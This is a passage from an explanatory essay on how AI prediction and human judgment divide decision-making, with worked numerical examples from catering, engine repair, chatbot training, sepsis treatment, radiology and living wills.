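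Better prediction can extend or reduce the machine's real authority, depending on how quickly people run out of attention and how much their judgment adds to a good prediction. In the model, having more high-stakes cases always extends the machine's authority, because people concentrate on those cases and leave the rest to the machine. In the manager's example, if the most valuable kind of decision became six times as common, the manager would do best to watch only those decisions.

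### Payoffs that only experience can teach

People can't work out every payoff in advance by thinking, and sometimes they have to try an option to learn what it is worth. In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) assume that people learn a payoff only by experiencing the state, and that they then remember it. A prediction helps them learn because they can't tell which payoff they have discovered unless they know which state they are in.

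In the caterer example, weddings and conferences are equally likely. After enough events, there is a 25% chance that the new menu has proved better with both groups, a 25% chance that the usual menu has, and a 50% chance that the better menu depends on the group. The caterer still needs the prediction only in the last case, where matching the menu to the guests earns 8 on average instead of 6, so the prediction is worth 2 per event. In the other two cases, the caterer can serve everyone the same menu and cancel the software.

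A company selling predictions to many such caterers would eventually lose half of them. It would also struggle to charge what the software is worth while they learn. A caterer whose first lesson was disappointing can expect to gain less from further lessons, and Agrawal and colleagues show that a patient seller does best by setting the price low enough to keep that customer.

According to Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, people who ignore an algorithm's recommendation miss a chance to see whether it was right, so their distrust can persist even if the algorithm is good.

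The most direct way to learn the payoffs is to experiment. Serving the new menu once to a group costs the caterer 1 on average, because it earns 5 instead of 6, but the caterer then gains an average of 2 each time the group comes back. If each event counts for 90% as much as the one before, the whole series is worth about 74.5 to a caterer who tries the new menu once with each group, compared with 60 for one who never tries it. But if a failure cost 100 instead of earning nothing, each trial would cost 51 on average, and the caterer would do better not to experiment. Experiments are a good way to learn payoffs when failures do little harm and the situation recurs.

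The first model assumed that the decision-maker forgets a payoff as soon as the decision is over. This model drops that assumption, so thinking about guests who don't come today can still be useful, because they may come next month. In the original example, where weddings had a probability of 0.6, a caterer who knows both payoffs earns an average of 8 with a prediction and 7 without one. Once the caterer knows both payoffs, case-by-case judgment has become prespecified judgment, and the software can apply it for as long as the payoffs stay the same. The record of decisions can also be used to train a machine.

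### Inside the training loss or outside it

People who plan to supply the payoffs themselves need a model whose probabilities are useful whatever those payoffs turn out to be. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) studies whether engineers should build payoffs into a model's training or apply them afterwards to *calibrated* probabilities. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, events that it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

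Suppose a garage must decide whether to dismantle an engine that may be faulty. Dismantling a sound engine costs 3, and leaving a faulty one alone costs 2. By the same rule as for card payments, the garage should dismantle the engine when the chance of a fault is at least $3/(3+2)$, or 60%.

Engineers could instead make the training loss count each sound engine with weight $w_0 = 3$ and each faulty one with weight $w_1 = 2$. A model that believes the chance of a fault is $q$ would then report

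$$s(q) = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}.$$

This score exceeds 50% exactly when $q$ exceeds 60%, so a garage that dismantles every engine scoring above 50% makes the same decisions as before. If the model learned equally well both ways, the engineers could use either method.

In practice, training also limits how finely a model separates cases, and the weights can affect which cases it learns to separate. Suppose half the engines are faulty. Without weights, the model sorts them into two equal groups with a 30% and a 70% chance of a fault. The garage dismantles the second group, and its mistakes cost 0.75 per engine on average. Suppose that with weights, the model separates the engines less well, into groups with true chances of 45% and 55%. Neither group reaches the 60% limit, so the garage never dismantles anything and loses 1 per engine on average. Changing the limit can't recover the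 30% and 70% groups, because the model never learned to tell them apart.

Gans proves that, under certain assumptions, building the payoffs into training pulls the learned probabilities towards the average in this way. Training without the payoffs is then at least as good for every possible set of payoffs. This result suits case-by-case judgment because nobody knows during training which payoffs will apply.

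The main assumption is that the weights reduce the benefit of telling cases apart at every probability. Gans warns that common weightings can violate this assumption. Under his formula, for example, weights of 99 to 1 that average 1 reduce this benefit at probabilities above 1% but increase it below 1%. Someone screening for a very rare fault would have to check whether the theorem applies.

The experiments by Autor and colleagues support the general idea, though the practical gains varied. Better probabilities change a classification only when they move a case across the limit. For pneumonia, training without the weights and adjusting afterwards reduced the weighted loss by 7% and improved the classifications' value by about 6%. For an enlarged heart, the loss fell by 4.5% but the classifications' average value didn't change. In a test with cat images, the loss fell by 27% but the value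 rose by only 0.1%.

Gans also shows that building in the payoffs can be better, because detailed probabilities take attention to use. Suppose a mechanic gains 25 from a detailed tool but uses attention worth 10, and gains 22 from a coarser tool but uses attention worth 4. The coarser tool is better, with a net gain of 18 rather than 15. However, engineers could keep the detailed model and have separate software turn its output into simple advice, which would save attention without losing what the model learned. Gans points out that the argument for the coarser tool assumes users don't have this option.

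The same choice arises with chatbots. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for caution, and another scores 5 and 9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first answer totals 7.2 and the second 6.2, so strong training makes the chatbot give the first nearly every time. A user with the opposite weights would prefer the second answer, which they would score at 7.8 against 4.8 for the first. Gans calls this loss a "capability tax". The training helps if everyone wants the same thing and the scores are right. When people differ, it may be better to generate several answers and choose among them afterwards, though that takes more computing.

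### How good is human judgment?

The case for having people work out payoffs is weaker if they often get them wrong. In the first two models, judgment may be slow or miss something, but it never gives a wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists and behavioural economists have found many biases in human judgment. They leave open whether better prediction would correct these biases or make them worse.

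Suppose the caterer has a prediction but reaches the right conclusion about the new menu only three times in four. The expected payoff falls from 7.2 to about 6.1, barely above the 6 from serving the usual menu without thinking. If the caterer is right less than about 73% of the time, thinking lowers the expected payoff.

Evidence from courts suggests that many people make worse decisions than an algorithm when they overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% performed better in both accuracy and fairness. The paper offers suggestive evidence that the better-performing judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to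 striking events.

The bail study is mainly evidence about prediction, since whether a defendant will commit an offence before trial is a fact about the world. But two judges could agree on the chance of an offence and still disagree about how bad it would be to jail a parent of young children who would have caused no trouble. A measure of accuracy can't show which judge's payoffs are better. So the study gives a good reason to limit overrides based on hunches about risk, but a weaker reason to limit overrides based on values.

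Studies in other fields support the same conclusion about prediction. Gans cites an experiment in which radiologists knew that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated, yet many overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports that Alex Moehring also found disappointing results after giving AI tools to radiologists and fact-checkers.

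People can also fail to step in when they are most needed. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people monitored recommendations and could adjust them. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and they made smaller changes when they did adjust the worst ones. Having a person involved made people more willing to use the system but could make its decisions less accurate. That is a serious problem for an organisation that relies on people to catch rare disasters.

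Showing people how an algorithm works doesn't necessarily make them more willing to follow it. In a field study described in MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, employees who allocated goods were more willing to follow a model they couldn't interpret than one they could. They sometimes overruled the simpler model because they could inspect it, but trusted the uninterpretable one because they knew colleagues had developed and tested it. How often they overruled the simpler model doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

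Organisations may do better if they decide in advance what kinds of override to allow. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) interviews researchers who studied loan decisions and found that results improved when lenders carefully designed how people interact with the model instead of leaving it informal. The researchers recommend pointing out cases where the model may be wrong and setting rules for when and how to override it. They also recommend checking which errors become more or less common, since a change that leaves overall accuracy the same can still replace cheap mistakes with expensive ones.

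Overrides can also reveal what the objective left out. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, studied craftworkers who overruled an AI system and found two reasons for it. The workers used information from their senses that the system didn't have, which improves the prediction. They also acted on motives that were central to their craft but made little sense in terms of economic efficiency. A company that counted every departure from the efficient choice as a mistake would miss the second reason. Asking people to record why they overruled the system would help the company distinguish an omitted payoff from a poor prediction.

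### Does the judge have to be human?

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2018 that only people could work out payoffs. In a 2025 interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal still says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. The mathematics doesn't depend on that assumption. If a machine with the same effectiveness did the caterer's thinking, the table of payoffs would be the same. Judgment must only take time or effort and reach conclusions that match what the owner cares about.

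Prediction and judgment can be hard to separate in practice, as evidence from call centres shows. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) discusses a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI tool increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% for novices and less skilled workers. The most experienced agents gained little. In Agrawal and colleagues' explanation, the best agents had been better mainly at predicting which response would work, so the tool closed the gap. They expect AI to widen the gap in jobs where people differ mainly in judgment.

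But they also suggest that the tool may help novices by predicting how a skilled colleague would handle the call. That colleague's response reflects judgment as well as prediction, such as judgment about when it is worth giving an angry customer a refund. A tool that copies the response could pass on both, even if nobody has written down the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues now accept that more sophisticated AI "may redefine which forms of judgment remain scarce".

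## Why medical decisions often need fresh judgment

A call-centre tool can copy a good agent's answer because most callers with the same problem want the same thing. In medicine, though, two patients with the same illness and test results can often have good reasons to choose different treatments.

### From a prediction to a decision

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before it is worth treating. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, which sets out their model, $p$ is the probability of disease. Let the benefit $B$ be how much better it is to treat a patient who has the disease than to leave that patient untreated. Let the harm $H$ be how much worse it is to treat a patient who doesn't have it. By the same reasoning as for the bank's limit on card payments, treatment is worthwhile when

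$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}.$$

The rule works for tests as well as treatments.

Suppose software gives a 20% chance that a spot on a patient's lung is cancer. The doctor can take a biopsy now or wait three months and scan again. For a healthy patient of fifty, the harm of an unnecessary biopsy might be 1 and the benefit of finding a cancer early might be 19. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the chance of cancer is above 5%, so the doctor should take one, with an expected gain of $0.2 \times 19 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3$. A second patient has weak lungs, so the needle is more dangerous and surgery would help less if the spot were cancer. For this patient the harm is 6 and the benefit is 14, which raises the threshold to 30%. The doctor should wait, because a biopsy would have an expected loss of 2.

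The first patient might also have a stroke before the appointment and become frail. The benefits and harms of each option could then look like the second patient's, although nothing on the scan has changed.

Medical decisions depend on more than health. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows for medical, monetary and psychosocial burdens, and for the loss of other opportunities. A patient who looks after a disabled child may mind a week in hospital far more than a neighbour with the same lung condition.

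*The threshold model revisited* also considers cases where the probabilities and the payoffs depend on each other. Decades of smoking, for example, make a spot more likely to be cancer and also damage the lungs. Suppose this history raises the predicted chance of cancer from 20% to 28% and the threshold for a biopsy from 5% to 30%. The smoker should then wait despite the higher chance of cancer, because 28% is below the new threshold. Software that updated the prediction but kept the old threshold would recommend the biopsy.

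### When the diagnosis settles the treatment

Many medical decisions don't need fresh judgment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a disease that doctors may treat even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving chemotherapy, because the drugs are toxic. They could agree on thresholds like these once and apply them to nearly every patient.

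Goldfarb and Lindsay make the same distinction between diagnoses. When a diagnosis leads to a clear treatment, the developer of an AI system can build the treatment in, and the doctor has little left to decide. They contrast this with diabetes, depression and hypertension, where treatment varies widely, partly because patients' needs do. For example, a blood pressure drug that sometimes causes dizziness may suit an accountant but not a roofer with the same readings.

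The physician Albert (1978) made an older and broader version of this argument in *Decision Theory in Medicine*. Strictly speaking, a utility function belongs to one person. Finding it requires offering that person a series of gambles, and the answers may change with time. Albert concluded that having to repeat this for each patient and each decision "seems to severely limit" the use of decision theory for individuals. Most of the analyses Albert reviewed had instead taken their utilities from the same experts who estimated the probabilities.

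Kassirer had already replied to such criticisms, arguing that the payoffs are often much the same from patient to patient and from month to month, and that an imperfect analysis can still be considerably better than informal reasoning.

How far Kassirer's reply applies depends on the predictions. Suppose every reasonable patient's threshold for a biopsy lies between 5% and 30%, and the software examines 1,000 spots. It gives 700 of them a probability below 5%, 100 a probability above 30%, and the other 200 a probability in between. The hospital can settle the 800 cases outside that range in advance without knowing what those patients value, and needs to discuss values only with the remaining 200. So payoffs are personal, as Albert says, but the hospital doesn't need a fresh set for every decision.

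A doctor's view of the payoffs can also be unreliable. Albert cites experiments in which experts estimated probabilities fairly well when the values at stake were fixed, but made choices that implied inconsistent payoffs when the values varied.

### Patients who haven't made up their minds

Patients may not know what they want, even when a doctor asks them. The economists Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare* that people facing a treatment decision often have no well-formed preferences about the outcomes. Someone who has never had a stoma (an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag) can't easily say how bad ten years with one would be. Part of a doctor's job is to help patients find out what they think.

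Bundorf and Polyakova doubt that the usual ways of giving automated advice can replace fresh judgment. One way is to recommend the options that satisfied people with similar characteristics. They object that this assumes those people chose well, when a lot of evidence shows that consumers often don't. They add that if people like you made great decisions, you wouldn't need advice. This second objection is a little hasty. A man who hasn't had prostate surgery could learn what living with its side effects is like from a thousand men who have, even if some of them chose badly.

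A machine can also act as an expert and recommend treatments. But if it recommends the same treatment to everyone with the same prognosis, it ignores the differences between patients that it was supposed to take into account. Bundorf and Polyakova therefore expect better prediction to lead doctors to do more to help patients form preferences. They wrote this in December 2022, before many people had used chatbots for medical questions. Their argument is stronger against software that only issues recommendations than against language models, which can also ask patients what matters to them and explain what life with a stoma is like.

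Some patients write down their wishes beforehand in a living will, and researchers have tried to predict the wishes of those who can't speak for themselves.

### Two centimetres of height

Patients aren't the only people with a stake in a medical decision, even when they know what they want. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) compare two boys whose doctor might prescribe growth hormone. The first is eight and shorter than 97% of boys his age. His hormone level is very low, and he has a rare mutation that explains it. Hardly anyone would object to treating him.

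The second boy is fourteen and at the tenth percentile for height. His hormone level is borderline, and his shortness has no known cause. His bones are slightly mature for his age, so he has little time left to grow. Experts disagree about what hormone level counts as a deficiency, and better evidence might settle that. But Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy is about whether the possible benefit is worth the risks and the trouble. The boy may think even a chance of two more centimetres is worth two years of daily injections.

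If the boy has a 30% chance of gaining the two centimetres, values them at 10 and rates the burden of the injections at 2, treatment has an expected value of $0.3 \times 10 - 2 = 1$ for him. A doctor who thinks the extra height is worth only 4 would calculate −0.8. An insurer would also subtract the price of the drug, which the drug's manufacturer would count as income.

Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, the case of a short fourteen-year-old and told it to respond as the doctor, then the insurance company, then the parents. The model adopted each perspective. This demonstration doesn't measure how often models do so, but it shows that even when a model can argue from any party's values, someone still has to choose whose values it should use.

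If nobody chooses, the model's default depends partly on the people who rated its answers in training. InstructGPT, one of GPT-4's predecessors, learned from about 40 contractors. Developers of medical chatbots now also use grading criteria that physicians write.

Value judgments can also enter into what looks like a pure prediction. Doctors use a blood test and a simple equation to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, which helps them decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines adjusted the equation for Black patients because this brought the estimate closer to a more laborious direct measurement. Yu and colleagues describe how hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended an equation without race that balanced accuracy against fairness. Choosing how much accuracy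 to give up was a decision about payoffs, even though it concerned a formula for predicting kidney function.

### A standard price for a year of life

Health services can't interview every patient before setting a budget, so many of them use standard payoffs. The *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, gives a year in full health a score of 1 and death a score of 0. States that people consider worse than death have negative scores. The payoff of a treatment is the sum of the scores over the years the patient can expect to live:

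$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_{t} q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the score for year $t$.

Yu and colleagues describe several ways to find the scores. In a *time trade-off*, people say how many years in good health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. If they say seven, the condition scores 0.7. In a *standard gamble*, they choose between living with the condition for certain and a gamble that gives them normal health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills them. The interviewer varies $p$ until they have no preference, and that value of $p$ is the score. Because these methods take a long time, researchers usually survey a sample of the public and apply the results to everyone.

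Comparing treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) works quite well for an agency. A treatment that costs 30,000 and adds two QALYs costs 15,000 per QALY, while one that costs the same and adds half a QALY costs 60,000 per QALY. The agency can set a limit in advance and apply it to every new drug.

The public's score for a condition can give the wrong answer for an individual patient. Suppose an operation would cure a condition but reduce life expectancy from 20 years to 12. If the public scores the condition at 0.5, living with it is worth 10 QALYs and the operation is worth 12, so the operation looks better. A patient who has grown used to the condition over many years might score it at 0.8, which makes living with it worth 16 QALYs, more than the operation's 12.

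Using the public's ratings of a condition instead of patients' can also be unfair. Many sighted people think going blind would be terrible, so a survey of the public may give blindness a low score. An agency that uses this score counts a year of a blind person's life as worth less than a year of a sighted person's.

The sum also assumes that a year's score doesn't depend on the years around it. A year of painful treatment counts the same whether it comes before a recovery or before death. Many patients would disagree, and their reasons raise a harder problem than differences between people do.

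### When each decision changes the next one

Medicine is usually a *dynamic setting*, where decisions follow one another and the state, options or payoffs change between them. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor in intensive care who must decide when to start and adjust antibiotics, fluids, other drugs and a ventilator. Each choice affects both the patient's health and which treatments will be possible later.

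This makes even the first payoff hard to state. The biopsy's benefit of 19 assumed that the patient would have surgery if the result was positive. If the patient is only 50% likely to agree to surgery, and the biopsy is otherwise useless, the benefit falls to 9.5 and the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If the patient is only 10% likely to agree, the benefit is 1.9 and the threshold is about 34%, which is above the 20% prediction, so the doctor should wait. The patient therefore has to judge how he or she would respond to a diagnosis before deciding on the test.

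New options can also appear over time. Albert describes an analysis of a diagnostic test called the lymphangiogram that left out a new and less risky alternative, the gallium scan, which a later publication added. Scoring the original options more carefully would not have fixed the omission. Albert expected analyses to miss important options whenever a problem was ambiguous or the technology was changing quickly.

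A patient's aims can also change during treatment. Someone with advanced cancer may begin chemotherapy hoping for a cure, later want only to be well enough to attend a daughter's wedding, and after the wedding want to be free of pain. A drug that was very valuable to the patient at the start could, at the same dose, do more harm than good by the end.

### Putting the patient's history into the state

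The mathematical reply to all this is the one that applied to the couple bidding on a house: a full enough state would already include whatever changes the payoffs. Write $u_t(x, \theta)$ for the payoff of treatment $x$ in medical state $\theta$ at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be everything relevant that has happened to the patient up to then. One can always define a single function $U$ such that

$$u_t(x, \theta) = U\big(x, (\theta, h_t)\big).$$

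On this view, the function $U$ stays fixed and only its inputs change. The patient who became frail moved from one row of the table to another, and the payoffs in the table stayed the same.

The reply is mathematically correct and often useful. A hospital that records frailty can set a biopsy threshold in advance of 5% for robust patients and 30% for frail ones. It can account for pregnancy, a previous bad reaction to a drug or living alone in the same way. Many changes that seem to call for fresh judgment only require the database to record another fact.

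But the equation doesn't help anyone write $U$ down. To do that, the people setting the payoffs must have foreseen what will matter and be able to describe it. The team that left out the gallium scan, for example, had no row for it. A doctor can code "had a stroke in March", but "has stopped hoping for a cure and doesn't want the children to know" is harder to put in a form that software can use. Albert thought that even a complete list of actions and outcomes was "beyond specification for many medical problems".

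Finally, the software has to be able to measure what the patient wants. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system can't make good decisions if it lacks information that the doctors used, such as an existing heart condition. A change in the patient's wishes is less likely to be recorded than a heart condition.

One version of the reply still depends on case-by-case judgment. In this version, the state includes what the patient wants right now, and $U$ gives the highest payoff to whatever that is. This rule is simple and never goes out of date, but somebody has to work out what the patient wants in each case, at the time, and that judgment becomes an input to the rule.

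### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a well-known attempt to learn a whole sequence of medical decisions, illustrates these difficulties. Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published the system in 2018. It learned from hospital records to recommend doses of two treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. The treatments are fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, and doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when.

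Researchers developed the system on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and tested it on about 79,000 admissions elsewhere. The system divided each patient's first three days or so into four-hour steps and used 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to sort patients into 750 states. At each step, it chose among five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. Its short objective gave it +100 for each patient alive after 90 days and −100 for each patient who died. The test records didn't cover 90 days, so the test used survival in hospital instead. The system looked for the doses with the highest expected total score.

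This objective is clear by the standard of the two conditions, because it has a payoff for every ending in the data and the payoff was fixed before any prediction. Survival is also a better goal than the obvious alternatives. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' reply to critics, explains why they didn't reward good blood pressure. Earlier trials had found that treatments aimed at improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could make long-term survival worse. Senior doctors warn their juniors about "making the numbers look good" for the same reason.

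Still, the score is the same for all survivors. Suppose one plan saves 80% of patients but leaves half the survivors severely disabled, and another saves 78% and leaves a tenth of the survivors severely disabled. The AI Clinician's objective scores the first plan higher. If a patient rates healthy survival at 1, disabled survival at 0.4 and death at 0, the first plan has an expected value of 0.56 and the second about 0.73.

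The developers also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive. They identified these patients as those who had received vasopressors, had come off them by the end of the recorded period and had died within a day. Excluding them was sensible, since the system would otherwise have learned from doctors with a different aim. But the objective therefore does not account for the point at which survival stops being the goal, and anyone using the system would have to recognize that point without its help.

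### What the records could and couldn't prove

The AI Clinician's developers estimated that its choices were worth 84.5 on their scale, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. They couldn't test the system on patients, so they calculated its score from records, giving more weight to patients whose doctors had done what the system would have done.

Few patients receive treatment that matches a long sequence of recommendations. With 25 actions and 18 four-hour steps, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible sequences. If doctors agreed with the system 80% of the time at each step, they would agree at all 18 steps in only 1.8% of cases, or about 69 of 3,855 patients. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, report that an evaluation of a sepsis policy on a group of that size had effectively rested on a few dozen patients. They conclude that the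 method is most reliable for refining what doctors already do.

One group of critics, Jeter and colleagues, found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the calculation for that policy counts only patients who received no drugs, and those were the healthiest. They added that the same bias couldn't explain their own system's score, because the system recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. The bias explains why the no-drug policy scored so well, but it also confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy nobody should follow.

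The four-hour steps may also cause problems. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to test this common way of dividing records. Systems trained on regular steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times, and the usual tests on past data couldn't detect this weakness.

In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues described their system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

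### Sepsis systems by 2026

Later researchers have tried objectives that combine more measures. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a system to decide when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already on a first. Its reward combined deaths in hospital, blood pressure, organ failure, the dose of the first drug and blood lactate, using weights the researchers set beforehand. In records from 227 other hospitals, the system would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying.

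*ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to such studies, urges caution because the benefit is larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death was about 5% lower, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that using vasopressin earlier doesn't reduce mortality in septic shock.

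The AI Clinician's wider strategy of more vasopressors and less fluid has a similar record. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found two large randomised trials in which starting vasopressors early for everyone didn't improve survival. The review suggests that only some patients benefit, and it cites the 2026 international guidelines, which limit giving vasopressors alongside fluids to unstable patients, decided case by case.

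Neither result refutes a system that picks the right moment for each patient, because such a system doesn't recommend a uniform rule. But *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, still lists a lack of prospective studies of patient outcomes among the field's limitations. The standard of care also keeps changing, so a system trained on ten-year-old records learned from doctors who followed different advice. According to SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the new guidelines contain 129 statements, and 46 cover matters that earlier editions didn't address.

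VentPilot, a system for choosing ventilator settings, takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations spent 3.1 to 5 more days free of a ventilator, but nobody had assigned them to that care. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) is mainly about whether the care caused the difference. Even if a trial confirmed the benefit, an objective that includes doctors' preferences about ventilation might not reflect the patient's.

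In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) showed doctors advice from a system that recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death in hospital. Across 6,928 past patients, the system's recommendations scored better than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and those for whom a wide range of treatments was reasonable. Severe illness alone did not make the system perform worse, which suggests that the problem was complexity rather than severity.

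Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment:

| | Share of decisions the experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Always following the system's single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians who saw the single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians who saw a list of options to avoid | 42.9% |

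The physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. When it was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Several wrote that seeing it made them think harder about the case. They also did better than unaided physicians, but that difference could be due to chance. Their lead over physicians who were shown options to avoid was statistically significant.

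The system's weakness in complex cases and the need to treat septic patients individually are mostly evidence that outcomes are hard to predict. Nearly everyone involved wants the patient to live, so better prediction could remove much of the need for case-by-case decisions in sepsis. But a family would still have to decide whether to continue treatment that is likely to leave the patient severely disabled.

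### Radiology

In radiology, prediction makes up more of the work, and a hospital can often decide once how to weigh the possible outcomes, as it can for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within about five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, about 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that his forecast had been too broad, since he had meant it to cover only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

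Software now reads some medical images alone. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for a system that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly confident that they are normal, and leaves the rest to people. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women tested a more cautious approach to breast screening. Software estimated the risk of cancer on each mammogram, and one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read those with low scores. Early results showed that reading work fell by 44%, and results from January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than under the usual system.

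The survival of radiology as a profession isn't good evidence that it needs fresh judgment, because demand for scans has grown, hospitals worry about liability, and radiologists do much more than read images. Bundorf and Polyakova mention other economists' view that machines may more easily replace specialists who have less contact with patients, and autonomous reading of normal X-rays fits that view.

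A screening programme can decide in advance how suspicious a mammogram must be before it calls a woman back, because the next step is more tests, which most women would want. A rule like that helps less when a scan for a broken rib shows an unexpected spot on the lung of a ninety-year-old with dementia. The software may estimate the risk of cancer very accurately, but the family and the doctor still have to decide whether this patient would be better off without a biopsy.

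## Stating or predicting a patient's wishes in advance

Twenty years earlier, the ninety-year-old with dementia might have written down what doctors should do. In a *living will*, people state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. They are trying to settle payoffs for situations they haven't faced, so living wills are a long-running human test of the advance condition. American law has encouraged living wills for decades, and a 1990 federal law requires that patients be told they can write down their wishes.

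### What a living will needs in order to work

In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue that the policy of promoting living wills has failed. For it to succeed, people must write the documents, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The documents must then reach the people making the decisions, who must understand and follow them. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that none of this happens reliably and that most of it can't.

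Living wills fail partly for practical reasons. Only about 18% of Americans had one at the time. When researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had written one, they found it in only 16%. Fagerlin and Schneider consider getting living wills into patients' charts the easiest problem to fix, but they think it would cost too much.

Knowing what one will want is harder. In one study they cite, 201 elderly people chose a treatment 12% of the time when researchers described it negatively and 30% of the time when they described it positively. Over three-quarters changed their minds at least once, even though the medical situation stayed the same. Many of these people probably had no settled preference to write down.

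Stating a wish clearly is difficult too. Early living wills were too vague to apply to a particular case, and the detailed questionnaires that followed covered more than patients could understand. When Schneider asked people what was in their living wills, the usual answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Fagerlin and Schneider contrast living wills with property wills, which work fairly well because most people have few possessions and few likely heirs, and because lawyers have had centuries to develop standard wording.

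A living will also usually lists treatments rather than how much the patient values each outcome, so it can depend on a mistaken prediction. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated how often resuscitation works were more likely to want it. Suppose a woman rates a good recovery at 10, a failed attempt at −2 and death without an attempt at 0. If she believes resuscitation works half the time, its expected value is 4, so she asks for it. If the true rate for someone in her condition is 10%, the expected value is −0.8, and her instruction is wrong even though her ratings are the same.

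### How long a wish lasts

Fagerlin and Schneider cite a pooled analysis of eleven studies in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same (range 57% to 89%). In one study, patients wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a hospital stay, but their desire for it returned almost to its original level within three to six months.

A more recent review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), found more change among seriously ill patients. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of the studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Patients' wishes often changed along with their health, mood or understanding of the illness. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, and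 rely less on wishes recorded beforehand.

Their measure overstates how often a living will would be wrong, because it counts a patient as unstable after a single change, even if the patient later changes back. Studies that asked more often found more instability, partly because each repeat gives patients another chance to switch. Suppose patients choose between two answers and have a 10% chance of switching each time someone asks again. After six repeats, 47% will have switched at least once, but only 37% will differ from their first answer. Even so, living wills that are wrong for a third of patients are a poor guide to life-and-death decisions.

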